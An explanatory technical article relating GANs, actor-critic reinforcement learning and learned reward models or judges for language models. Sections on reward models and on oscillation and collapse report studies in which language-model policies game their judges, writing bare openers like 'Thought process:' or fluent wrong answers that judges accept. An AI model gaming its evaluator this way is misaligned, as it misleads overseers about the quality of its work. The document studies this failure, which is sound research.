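# Generative adversarial networks and actor-critic methods as one adversarial optimization game

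## What are GANs, actor-critic methods and learned judges?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn in competition. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as images. The discriminator learns to tell these samples from real data, and the generator learns to raise the score the discriminator gives them. Actor-critic methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system uses rewards to learn which actions to take. They also pair two networks. The actor, or policy, chooses the actions, and the critic estimates the future reward that follows an action. Many language models now go through similar training. The language model is the policy, and its reward is the score from a learned judge, which may be a reward model built from human preferences or a second language model that grades answers.

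Discriminators, critics and learned judges are all evaluators, meaning learned models that score another model's output. Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, pointed out that only the evaluator has direct access to the real data in a GAN or the rewards in an actor-critic method. The model that produces the output learns only from the evaluator's signals, so errors in those signals affect what it learns.

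Training a network means changing its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in small steps along the gradient, which is the direction that most improves some objective.

### The GAN game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. Their generator $G$ maps a noise vector $z$ to a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ maps any sample $x$ to a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. Both networks play for a single quantity, where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average:

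$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

$V$ is high when the discriminator gives real samples a high probability and generated samples a low one. The discriminator's updates raise $V$ and the generator's updates lower it, though the generator can affect only the right-hand term.

For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator has a simple formula. Write $p_{\text{gen}}$ for the distribution of the generator's samples. At each point $x$ the discriminator's output $y$ should maximize $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log y+p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1-y)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

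$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

For instance, $D^*$ is two thirds where real samples are twice as common as generated ones. Substituting $D^*$ into $V$ gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. This divergence measures how much the distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best against a perfect discriminator when it matches the data distribution exactly, and $D^*$ is then one half everywhere.

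Goodfellow and colleagues proved this convergence guarantee by assuming that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that the generator's distribution can be changed directly rather than through a network's parameters. Real training satisfies neither assumption. Finding the best discriminator for each new generator takes far too much computation, so they alternated $k$ discriminator steps with one generator step and used $k = 1$ in their experiments.

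The minimax loss also gives the generator very little gradient early in training. The generator's samples are poor at that stage, so the discriminator rejects them with confidence, and $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ is almost flat in that region. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the generator should maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead. If the discriminator computes a raw score $u$ and converts it to a probability $D=1/(1+e^{-u})$, the slope with respect to $u$ has size $D$ for the minimax loss and $1-D$ for the replacement. For a sample with $D=0.01$, the replacement's gradient with respect to $u$ is therefore 99 times as large.

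Practitioners call this the non-saturating loss and usually choose it. It keeps the same fixed point as the minimax version, but the generator's loss is no longer exactly the negative of the discriminator's, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Goodfellow's later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) treats the minimax version as mostly of interest for theoretical analysis.

### How a critic learns, and how an actor climbs it

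In reinforcement learning, an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. For a robot arm, the state might be the joint angles and velocities, and the action might be the torques on the joints. The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards, weighted by a discount factor $\gamma$ so that later rewards count less. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

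The value $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\mu$ from then on. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation, which for a deterministic policy is

$$Q^\mu(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\,Q^\mu(s',\mu(s'))\right]$$

The recursion lets a critic learn from single steps. Given a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, the algorithm computes the target $y=r+\gamma Q(s',\mu(s'))$ and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and $y$. The target includes the critic's own estimate for the next state, so an error in that estimate carries into the next round of learning. A discriminator's training targets are more reliable because its labels (real or generated) are always correct.

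With a handful of possible actions, a policy can simply take the one with the highest $Q$. Continuous actions rule this out. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, gave the example of an arm with seven joints: even three settings per joint make 2,187 actions, and finer control multiplies the number. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, avoided the search by moving the policy uphill on $Q$:

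$$\nabla_\theta J(\mu_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^\mu}\left[\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a Q^\mu(s,a)\Big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $\theta$ the actor's parameters and $\rho^\mu$ the discounted distribution of the states that the policy visits. The factor $\nabla_a Q$ gives the change in action that would raise the value, and $\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta$ converts it into a change of parameters. Changing the policy also changes which states it visits, but Silver and colleagues proved that the gradient needs no separate term for this shift. Their proof applies to the true $Q$, and they warned that an update using a learned critic instead may not increase $J$, even with a small step.

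The standard version for deep networks is DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which Lillicrap and colleagues built on this theorem. Its actor minimizes $-\mathbb{E}[Q(s,\mu(s))]$. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), which builds on DDPG, describes computing the gradient by ordinary backpropagation through the combined critic and actor. DDPG learns from stored past steps and computes its targets with slowly updated copies of both networks. With one set of hyperparameters, it solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks, including legged locomotion and driving. On the harder tasks, the critic's estimates were visibly worse, but the policies were often still good.

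### Reward models and language-model judges

There is no formula for a helpful answer, so a reward model learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. It usually does this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer $y^+$ to $y^-$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))})$, where $r$ is the score. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training as logistic regression on score differences. Because the formula uses only differences, adding ten points to every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that comparisons can identify only relative rewards. For example, the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is a language model of 72 billion parameters with a single linear layer on top that outputs the score.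 The paper trains it for one pass over the preference data, reports that longer training did not help, and treats the score as a proxy for quality.

A language-model judge needs only a prompt, with no such fitting. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, then replies YES for a reward of 1 or NO for a reward of 0. Other judges work without a reference answer or grade against a written rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a rubric judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, where the bias might favor long or flattering answers. On this account, reward hacking is training that increasingly optimizes the bias rather than the quality. A judge can be frozen, with its parameters fixed throughout training,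 or co-trained, so that it keeps learning from the policy's current outputs as a discriminator does.

### Pathwise and score-function gradients

There are two ways to update the policy's parameters using an evaluator's score $f(x)$. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues derive both in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019).

The pathwise gradient applies when the output is a smooth function of the parameters and some noise, $x=g(\epsilon,\theta)$. The chain rule then gives

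$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)]=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_x f(x)\,\nabla_\theta x\right]$$

The evaluator has to be differentiable, and it supplies a direction for every pixel or torque. GANs and DDPG both learn this way.

The score-function gradient, which also goes by the name REINFORCE, uses the identity $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$ to arrive at

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)]=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

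The "score" in the name is the statistician's term for $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$, not the evaluator's score. The policy samples some outputs, the evaluator rates them, and the update raises the probability of each in proportion to its rating. The evaluator can be a black box. The method works for discrete and continuous outputs and is correct on average, but *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes that it can have high variance.

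In a toy case, the output is $x=\theta+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise, and the evaluator returns $f(x)=x$, so the true gradient is 1. The pathwise estimate is exactly 1 for every sample. The score-function estimate is $x(x-\theta)$, which averages 1 but has variance $\theta^2+2$, or 102 when $\theta$ is 10. Subtracting a baseline of $\theta$ from $f(x)$ keeps the average at 1 and reduces the variance to 2. The pathwise estimate does not always have lower variance. Mohamed and colleagues show that its variance grows as $f$ becomes more sharply peaked, and a learned $f$ changes shape during training.

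Some actor-critic methods use the critic only as a baseline of this kind. Pfau and Vinyals observe that even a bad critic then leaves the gradient unbiased, because any such baseline does. Methods such as DDPG instead train the actor to increase the critic's estimate, so errors in the critic can bias the gradient. Pfau and Vinyals expect these methods to have problems like those of GANs.

Language models generate discrete tokens, which have no intermediate values to differentiate through. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) explains that discrete variables have no pathwise derivative, only smoothed substitutes. Most reinforcement learning on language models therefore uses score-function updates. One popular algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward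 from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and reinforces the answers that scored above average.

The type of gradient affects which of the evaluator's errors a policy can find. A pathwise gradient can lead towards outputs the policy has never produced, if the evaluator's slope points there, whereas a score-function update can only reinforce outputs the policy already produces occasionally. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with GRPO and judges that accept worthless answers such as a lone "{". They multiplied how often the policy wrote each worthless pattern by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of their main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest product was the first to take over. The pattern the judge accepted most readily came first in only 6. They had to plant the patterns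 by fine-tuning, since the original model had written them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The result therefore shows which flaw a policy exploits first when it already writes several such patterns, but is little evidence of how often ordinary training leads it to write them.

### Oscillation, collapse and exploited evaluators

By 2016 both GANs and actor-critic methods had a reputation for being hard to train, and the complaints were much the same.

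One is oscillation. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), Metz, Poole and colleagues trained a small GAN on points from eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator put nearly all its samples on one cluster at a time and kept moving around the circle, never covering all eight at once.

Another failure is collapse. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of a "Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many noise inputs to the same output. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar while training a language model. Partway through training, its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no reasoning. The judge, a model with 72 billion parameters, kept rewarding these answers. On a separate set of general questions, the same judge accepted "Thought process:" alone as a correct answer 67% of the time.

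An exploited evaluator can be much harder to notice. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems against a frozen judge twice its size. Over 150 steps, the share of answers to held-out problems that the judge accepted rose from 69% to 90%, while the share that were correct fell from 61% to 59%. The same training recipe raised accuracy by about five points when the reward was true correctness, so the recipe did not cause the drop. The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent. An even larger judge accepted one answer that was right until its last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

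Pfau and Vinyals hoped that researchers on GANs and on actor-critic methods would borrow each other's remedies for training problems. GAN researchers have since done a decade of work on stabilizing training, and language models have made learned judges far more common. How much of that work carries over depends on how closely the two kinds of training correspond, and on whether it still applies when the evaluator is frozen or the gradient no longer passes through it.

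## In what sense is a GAN an actor-critic method?

Pfau and Vinyals made the correspondence precise by describing a reinforcement learning problem in which a GAN's two networks act as actor and critic. They start from a structure that both methods share. In a bilevel problem, one model minimizes its loss $F$ on the assumption that a second model has already minimized its own loss $f$:

$$x^*=\arg\min_x F(x,y^*(x)),\qquad y^*(x)=\arg\min_y f(x,y)$$

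Here $x$ is the evaluator and $y$ is the model it scores. In a GAN, $F$ is the discriminator's classification loss and $f$ is the non-saturating generator loss. In an actor-critic method, $F$ is the critic's error in the Bellman equation and $f$ is minus the value of the actor's choices.

This shared structure is weak evidence of a close relationship. The formula has the evaluator in the outer problem, whereas the minimax formula for GANs has the generator there. Ordinary training alternates small steps without solving either nested problem. Many other methods also have this structure. *Beyond backpropagation* (2022) notes that replacing the critic with a learned model of the environment gives a similar formulation. The stronger claim depends on a specific decision process.

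### The image-drawing process

In this process, the actor's action sets every pixel of an image. The environment then displays either that image or a real one, choosing at random, and the reward is 1 for a real image and 0 for the actor's. The critic learns to predict the reward from the displayed image, which is exactly the discriminator's task. An ordinary actor-critic method would still differ from a GAN in a few ways, and Pfau and Vinyals list what it takes to make the two identical:

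- The actor must be blind to the state. Otherwise it could copy the real image.
- Nothing carries over from one round to the next. A blind actor can therefore still learn, and the critic has only an immediate reward to predict.
- The critic minimizes cross-entropy instead of squared error. Both losses are smallest when the prediction equals the probability that the image is real, so the optimal critic is $D^*$ either way.
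- The gradient that reaches the actor needs an extra scaling factor, because a generator follows the gradient of the discriminator's loss and an actor follows the gradient of the value itself.
- The actor does not update when the environment displays a real image. The critic can arrange this by setting its gradient to zero whenever the reward is 1.

The two updates then have the same form. The DDPG actor climbs

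$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a Q(s,a)\Big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\right]$$

and the generator climbs

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\nabla_\theta G_\theta(z)\;w(D(x))\,\nabla_x D(x)\Big|_{x=G_\theta(z)}\right]$$

In a GAN, the image replaces the action and the noise vector replaces the state, although the noise carries no information about the environment. The weight $w$ equals $1/(1-D)$ for the minimax loss and $1/D$ for the non-saturating loss. It changes the size of the evaluator's gradient with respect to each sample's pixels, but not its direction.

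Without this factor, the actor would maximize $D$ directly. The derivative of $D$ with respect to the discriminator's raw score is $D(1-D)$, and the actor's gradients early in training would be as weak as a minimax generator's.

### Why the true policy gradient is zero

The actor in this process cannot increase its expected reward. Its action does not affect whether the environment displays a real or a generated image, so every policy earns the same average reward (0.5 if real images are displayed half the time), and the true policy gradient is zero everywhere.

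The generator still has a gradient to follow because the discriminator scores the displayed image, not the effect of the generator's action. Suppose the critic instead received the image that the generator proposed, as a true $Q$ function would. Half the time, the environment would discard the proposal and give a reward of 1, whatever the proposal looked like. The correct value would be 0.5 for every proposal, and the generator would learn nothing. A critic that receives the displayed image learns that realistic features predict reward, even though adding them to a generated image does not increase the reward.

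A toy example shows the consequence. Suppose each image is a single pixel, white in 80% of the real data and in 20% of the generator's output. The best discriminator scores white at $0.8/(0.8+0.2)=0.8$ and black at 0.2, so the generator shifts towards white. If it overshoots and produces only white, the score for white falls to $0.8/1.8 \approx 0.44$ and the score for black rises to 1. The average reward from the environment stays at 0.5 throughout. Both scores equal 0.5 only when the generator produces white 80% of the time, and changing its output would then not raise its score.

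Pfau and Vinyals attribute the adversarial behavior of GANs to the actor moving where the critic predicts more reward but receiving no extra reward, which leads the critic to lower its estimate in that direction. In ordinary reinforcement learning, following an accurate critic raises the reward, so the critic does not need to lower its estimate. The construction therefore shows that the two algorithms can perform the same computations, but not that a discriminator estimates a policy's true value. Applying the deterministic policy gradient theorem to the true value in this process would leave the generator unchanged.

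Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, proposed a different mapping. He considers actor-critic methods less closely related to GANs because they contain no explicit minimax game. In his 1990 scheme for curious agents, one network chooses actions, a second predicts their effects, and the first network's reward is the second's prediction error. A GAN is then the case with one action per trial, where the effect to predict is whether the image belongs to the training set. With cross-entropy as the error, the reward for a generated image is $-\log(1-D)$, which is what a minimax generator maximizes. This reward does depend on the action, so its gradient is not zero. But the reward function changes whenever the discriminator learns, whereas the rewards in Pfau and Vinyals's environment are fixed.

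### Where the correspondence breaks

In the image process, the critic's training target does not include its own estimate of the next state's value, so training the critic is an ordinary prediction problem. Using such estimates, called bootstrapping, was a major source of instability for DDPG. When Lillicrap and colleagues removed the slowly updated network copies that compute the targets, learning was very poor in many environments. GAN theory offers little help with this problem because GANs do not bootstrap.

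The actor in the image process also has no influence on later states. A robot's action affects where the robot will be next and what data its critic will learn from. Pfau and Vinyals describe how an inaccurate critic can produce a bad policy, which then never explores the states that would correct the critic, so neither improves. But a GAN's discriminator keeps receiving real samples however bad the generator is.

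The optimal policies also differ. A fully observed decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a generator must be random to match a varied data distribution. Pfau and Vinyals connect this difference to the actor's blindness. Limited observation can make randomness useful. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) gives the example of a maze where the agent senses only its immediate surroundings. Different places look alike, and an agent without memory that always reacts to them in the same way loops forever without reaching the reward.

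The GAN generator needs to be random for a different reason than the blind agent in the maze. The agent earns more reward by acting randomly, whereas every policy in the image process earns 0.5. The one-pixel generator needs to be random only because the discriminator keeps learning and lowers the score of whatever the generator overproduces. If the discriminator were frozen with scores of 0.8 for white and 0.2 for black, the generator would do best by always producing white.

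### The stabilizing tricks of 2016

Pfau and Vinyals also listed the stabilizing techniques used in each field at the time. In the table, "yes" means the technique had improved training by 2016, "no" means nobody had yet demonstrated an improvement, and "n/a" means the technique did not apply.

| Technique | What it does | GANs | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing learning | Pauses a network that gets too far ahead | yes | yes |
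| Label smoothing | Replaces the labels 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values | yes | no |
| Historical averaging | Penalizes parameters for straying from their past average | yes | no |
| Minibatch discrimination | Lets the discriminator compare samples within a batch | yes | no |
| Batch normalization | Standardizes activations across a batch | yes | yes |
| Target networks | Compute the critic's targets with slowly changing copies | n/a | yes |
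| Replay buffers | Train the evaluator on stored past outputs | no | yes |
| Entropy regularization | Rewards the policy for varied actions | no | yes |
| Compatibility | Restricts the critic to a form that keeps the policy gradient unbiased | no | yes |

Only freezing and batch normalization had worked in both GANs and actor-critic methods, and the evidence for freezing in the latter was a personal communication. Pfau and Vinyals tried one transfer by giving a GAN a replay buffer of earlier images, but the GAN failed to produce correct samples in the long run, even for simple distributions. The table is useful as a record of what each field used in 2016 and as a source of experiments, but it provides little evidence that researchers can use the analogy to predict which tricks will transfer.

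### Imitation learning restores the states

Two other papers from 2016 linked GANs to reinforcement learning through imitation learning, and later work such as *Conditional Policy Generator for Dynamic Constraint Satisfaction and Optimization* (2025) cites them together with Pfau and Vinyals. Imitation learning trains a policy from an expert's demonstrations, without a reward signal. The simplest method, behavioral cloning, trains the policy to copy the expert's action in each recorded state. Small mistakes can then lead the policy into states the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger mistakes.

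Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), matched the expert's overall behavior instead. They worked with the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy $\pi$ visits each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

One established approach to imitation infers a cost function that explains the demonstrations and then optimizes a policy for that cost. Ho and Ermon proved that this procedure amounts to bringing the policy's occupancy measure close to the expert's. The penalty that the procedure places on cost functions determines how to measure closeness, and one choice leads to the objective

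$$\min_\pi\; D_{\text{JS}}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)-\lambda H(\pi)$$

where $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure and $H$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original GAN analysis, up to a constant factor. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the result and specifies that the derivation allows any cost function at all. A real discriminator network can represent only some of them.

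GAIL alternates between training a discriminator to distinguish the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's and training the policy to make its pairs look more like the expert's. The policy step uses a score-function update, which passes no gradient through the discriminator, and limits how far the policy can move. The discriminator provides a reward, and the algorithm estimates from sampled trajectories how much future reward follows each action. The discriminator is therefore closer to a co-trained reward model than to a critic.

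Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On all the harder physics tasks except a reaching task, its policies almost always achieved at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, they matched the expert with every amount of demonstration data tested, while behavioral cloning never exceeded 60%. On the reaching task, behavioral cloning needed less data than GAIL. Training GAIL took about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert on the true reward. These results are good evidence that adversarial training can work when actions affect later states and there is no pathwise gradient. They provide little evidence about whether a DDPG actor behaves like a generator.

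The pathwise gradient is possible in this setting too. *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Baram, Anschel and Mannor, 2016) added a learned model of the environment, which made the whole system differentiable and let the policy use the discriminator's gradient. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) kept the discriminator as a source of reward and trained a separate critic to predict the sum of those rewards. The actor followed this critic's gradient using TD3, a successor to DDPG. This method reduced the necessary interaction with the environment by an average factor of 10. Pfau and Vinyals had foreseen such a three-level problem, containing both a GAN and an actor-critic method.

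Kostrikov and colleagues also found a failure that has no counterpart in image generation. If a high $D$ means "expert", GAIL can use either $-\log(1-D)$ or $\log D$ as its reward. The choice affects only the strength of each sample's gradient for a generator, but the sign of the reward also matters for a policy that can prolong an episode. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive and encourages the policy to keep going, while $\log D$ is always negative and encourages it to stop early.

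In their example, an expert goes from a start state to a middle state and then to a goal. Another policy returns to the start once before reaching the goal. A fully trained discriminator scores the expert's two steps at 1/2 and 2/3 and the backward step near zero. With natural logarithms and a discount factor of 0.99, the positive reward adds up to about 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the loop. The policy can get more reward by looping even though the discriminator correctly identifies the wrong step. They fixed this by learning a reward for the state after an episode ends instead of setting it to zero.

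### The equivalence with inverse reinforcement learning

The tightest of these results concerns a GAN with a special discriminator. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) starts from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a cost $c(\tau)$ for each trajectory $\tau$, a full sequence of states and actions. The method assumes that the expert produces $\tau$ with probability $e^{-c(\tau)}/Z$, so lower-cost trajectories are more likely. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it exactly would require a sum over all trajectories, so an earlier algorithm, guided cost learning, estimates it from samples of a policy $q$ that it trains alongside the cost.

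Finn and colleagues put the same quantities into a discriminator:

$$D(\tau)=\frac{e^{-c(\tau)}/Z}{e^{-c(\tau)}/Z+q(\tau)}$$

This is the formula for $D^*$ with a learned estimate in place of the unknown data distribution and with the generator's actual density filled in. For the generator's loss they used the sum of the minimax and non-saturating losses. The denominators cancel, so the loss for a single trajectory is

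$$\log\frac{1-D(\tau)}{D(\tau)}=c(\tau)+\log q(\tau)+\log Z$$

Minimizing the generator's average loss over its trajectories favors low cost and high entropy, which is the policy objective in guided cost learning. Finn and colleagues also proved that the value of $Z$ that minimizes the discriminator's loss is the estimate guided cost learning uses. With that value, the two methods have the same gradient for the cost function. The result extends to energy-based models, which assign low energy to likely data, because the cost serves as the energy.

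The entropy term also produces the randomness that a generator needs. For a fixed cost function, the best $q$ is the distribution $e^{-c}/Z$, not the single lowest-cost trajectory. The ideal cost function does not depend on the current generator, since it only has to make $e^{-c}/Z$ match the data. Finn and colleagues suggested that this independence might make training more stable.

The equivalence requires a generator whose density is easy to compute. An ordinary GAN generator only produces samples, whereas a language model that writes one token at a time also gives the probability of its text. According to Pfau and Vinyals, their own result covers all GANs but only one decision process, while the result by Finn and colleagues covers a particular extension of GANs but holds wherever guided cost learning applies.

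An exact match between objectives did not guarantee a good algorithm. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran what they believed was the first practical test. On a simulated four-legged "ant", the method scored 461, against 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert. A discriminator that judged whole trajectories overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor learning signal. When they applied the same idea to single state-action pairs, the score rose to 1,239. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, also attributes the poor performance to the high variance of optimizing over whole trajectories.

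The special discriminator has an advantage over GAIL's, which ends at one half everywhere and so cannot serve as a reward for training a new policy. Fu and colleagues learned a reward that depended only on the state, then used it to train a new policy on an ant with two disabled legs. That policy scored 130, while GAIL's original policy scored −59 on the same ant and a policy trained on the true reward scored 316.

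### Separating the discriminator from the critic

A text-generation system can use both a discriminator and a critic. *ACTUAL* (Goyal, Ke and colleagues, 2017) uses a discriminator to score finished sequences and a critic to predict that score from a partial sequence. The generator updates its probability for every possible next token according to the critic's values, so no gradient has to pass through the discrete text.

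This separation explains why the discriminator could double as the critic in the image process. Generating an image takes one action, so the immediate reward is also the total future reward. When the generator writes a sentence, it takes many actions, and a critic has to estimate how much each token contributes to the final score. This requires bootstrapping again, so Goyal and colleagues used delayed copies of the generator and critic. They also found that they had to pre-train both networks, because the learning signal was otherwise too poor to teach the generator anything meaningful.

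On four text datasets, the method reduced test loss by only about 1% to 3% compared with ordinary next-token training. On Chinese poetry, it increased training loss from 29.8 to 32.7 while slightly reducing test loss, which suggests that it worked partly by limiting overfitting. The best-performing versions also kept some of the ordinary training objective. Goyal and colleagues reported no comparison with a generator that learned from the discriminator without a critic, so their experiments show that the combination can work but not how much the critic contributed.

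## Does it matter whether the evaluator is trained for accuracy or for opposition?

In a one-step problem, a critic and a discriminator can run the same computations, but they learn from different labels. Suppose a critic gives an action the score $q$, and the action then earns the reward $r$. The critic's loss is $(q-r)^2$, so a training step lowers the score if it was above $r$ and raises it if it was below. The actor's loss is $-q$, so its updates always push toward a higher score. The two networks' updates push the score in opposite directions only when the critic overestimates the action.

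A discriminator's loss opposes the generator's on every generated sample. The discriminator's loss on such a sample is $-\log(1-D)$, which has slope $D$ with respect to its raw score. This slope is always positive, so each training step on the sample lowers its score, however good the sample is. Only training on similar real samples raises the score again. The generator's loss always has a slope of the opposite sign, and in the minimax version the two slopes sum to zero.

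*Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) treats actor-critic training as a general-sum game because the critic's squared error is not the negative of the actor's loss. Both networks can succeed completely, the critic by making no errors and the actor by taking the best action. In a minimax GAN, by contrast, any gain for one network is an equal loss for the other.

### What is left at equilibrium

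Suppose an action $a$ earns the reward $-(a-2)^2$. A perfect critic reproduces this function, and the actor settles at $a=2$. The critic still gives higher scores to actions closer to 2, so a new actor could learn from it. A new generator could learn nothing from a perfect discriminator trained against a perfect generator, because that discriminator outputs one half for every sample, real or generated.

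However, the discriminator can keep ranking answers by quality until very late in training. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on four-digit multiplication with a co-trained judge that estimated whether each answer came from a reference set. The judge's accuracy fell towards 50% as the policy improved, but its scores still tracked how wrong the answers were. For example, if the policy is right 95% of the time and each problem has one right answer, an ideal discriminator scores that answer $1/(1+0.95)\approx 0.51$ and every wrong answer 0. It therefore separates right from wrong answers perfectly, even though it correctly labels only 52.5% of an even mixture of reference and generated answers.

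How well a critic ranks actions depends on its accuracy for actions the actor does not take. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the actor picks a number $\theta$ between −1 and 1 and receives a reward of $-\theta^2/5$, so the best choice is 0. The critic estimates the reward as $w\theta$ and learns only from the actor's current choice. Training settles at $\theta=w=0$, where the critic scores every action as 0, although an action of 1 would receive −0.2. The critic is right about the action the actor takes, but it is as uninformative about the others as a discriminator at equilibrium.

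### How an accurate evaluator becomes an opponent

The same example shows how a critic that only minimizes its error can still work against the actor. Suppose training starts at $\theta=0.5$ and $w=0.5$. The critic predicts a reward of 0.25, but the true reward is −0.05. The actor raises $\theta$ because the predicted reward increases with $\theta$, and the critic lowers $w$ because it overestimated. Once $w$ is negative, the actor lowers $\theta$ towards zero. $\theta$ overshoots because $w$ is still negative when $\theta$ reaches zero. The product $w\theta$ is then positive again, and the process repeats on the other side. Zheng and colleagues plotted the path of the two parameters and found that it cycled considerably before settling.

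Language-model judges can follow the same pattern. Suppose a policy finds an answer that its judge scores at 0.9 but that is worth only 0.3. Retraining the judge on correct labels for that answer lowers the score to 0.3, and the policy shifts to other answers, as a generator would. But correct labels would also have raised the score of an underrated answer. A discriminator's labels are always correct too, but they record whether an answer came from the references or the policy, regardless of its quality. Its correction therefore depends on how common the answer is in each. If an excellent answer makes up 10% of the references and 90% of the policy's output, an ideal discriminator scores it at $0.1/(0.1+0.9)=0.1$.

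Training the evaluator for opposition has an advantage when the policy should produce varied outputs. An accurate critic does not penalize a policy for always repeating the single best answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Right in the Right Way* that a discriminator can detect any feature that appears unusually often in generated text, so its reward penalizes mode collapse.

### Is "adversarial" the wrong word for actor-critic learning?

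There is a strong case that it matters. In actor-critic methods, the reward comes from outside the game, and the critic gains nothing when the actor does badly. A more accurate critic gives the actor a better gradient, whereas a near-perfect discriminator can leave a minimax generator with almost no gradient. Pfau and Vinyals describe the losses of an actor and a critic as normally complementary. In their image-drawing process, the losses conflict only because the actor cannot affect the reward. *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (2021) treats actor-critic learning as a general-sum game and proves, under its assumptions, that an actor whose gradient accounts for the critic's best response follows the true policy gradient. On this view, the apparent conflict comes from an imperfect critic and an actor that ignores how the critic will respond. Some methods deliberately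 make the critic adversarial, but the standard critic's loss contains no adversarial term.

One reply is that reinforcement learning has an exact minimax form. Dai, Shaw and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting the Actor with Dual Critic*, derived it from the Bellman equation for the optimal policy:

$$\max_{\alpha,\pi}\min_V\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}[V(s)]+\sum_{s,a}\alpha(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\big(R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-V(s)\big)$$

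Here $V(s)$ is the critic's estimate of the best return available from state $s$, $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states, and $\alpha$ is a set of state weights that the actor's side controls. The last bracket is positive where an action is worth more than the critic's estimate for that state. The actor gains by putting weight on such actions, and the critic responds by raising $V$ there. Dai and colleagues describe this as a competition in which the actor tries to break the Bellman equation and the critic tries to satisfy it.

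The result supports the word "adversarial" less strongly than it first appears to. The actor is trained to find cases where the critic's value estimates are too low, and finding them improves the policy. With one state and $\gamma=0$, the terms in $V$ cancel and the expression reduces to the average reward. The critic therefore drops out in the one-step setting, which is where a GAN is most adversarial. Dai and colleagues call their two networks' updates cooperative. Their algorithm also differs from DDPG, whose critic minimizes a separate error.

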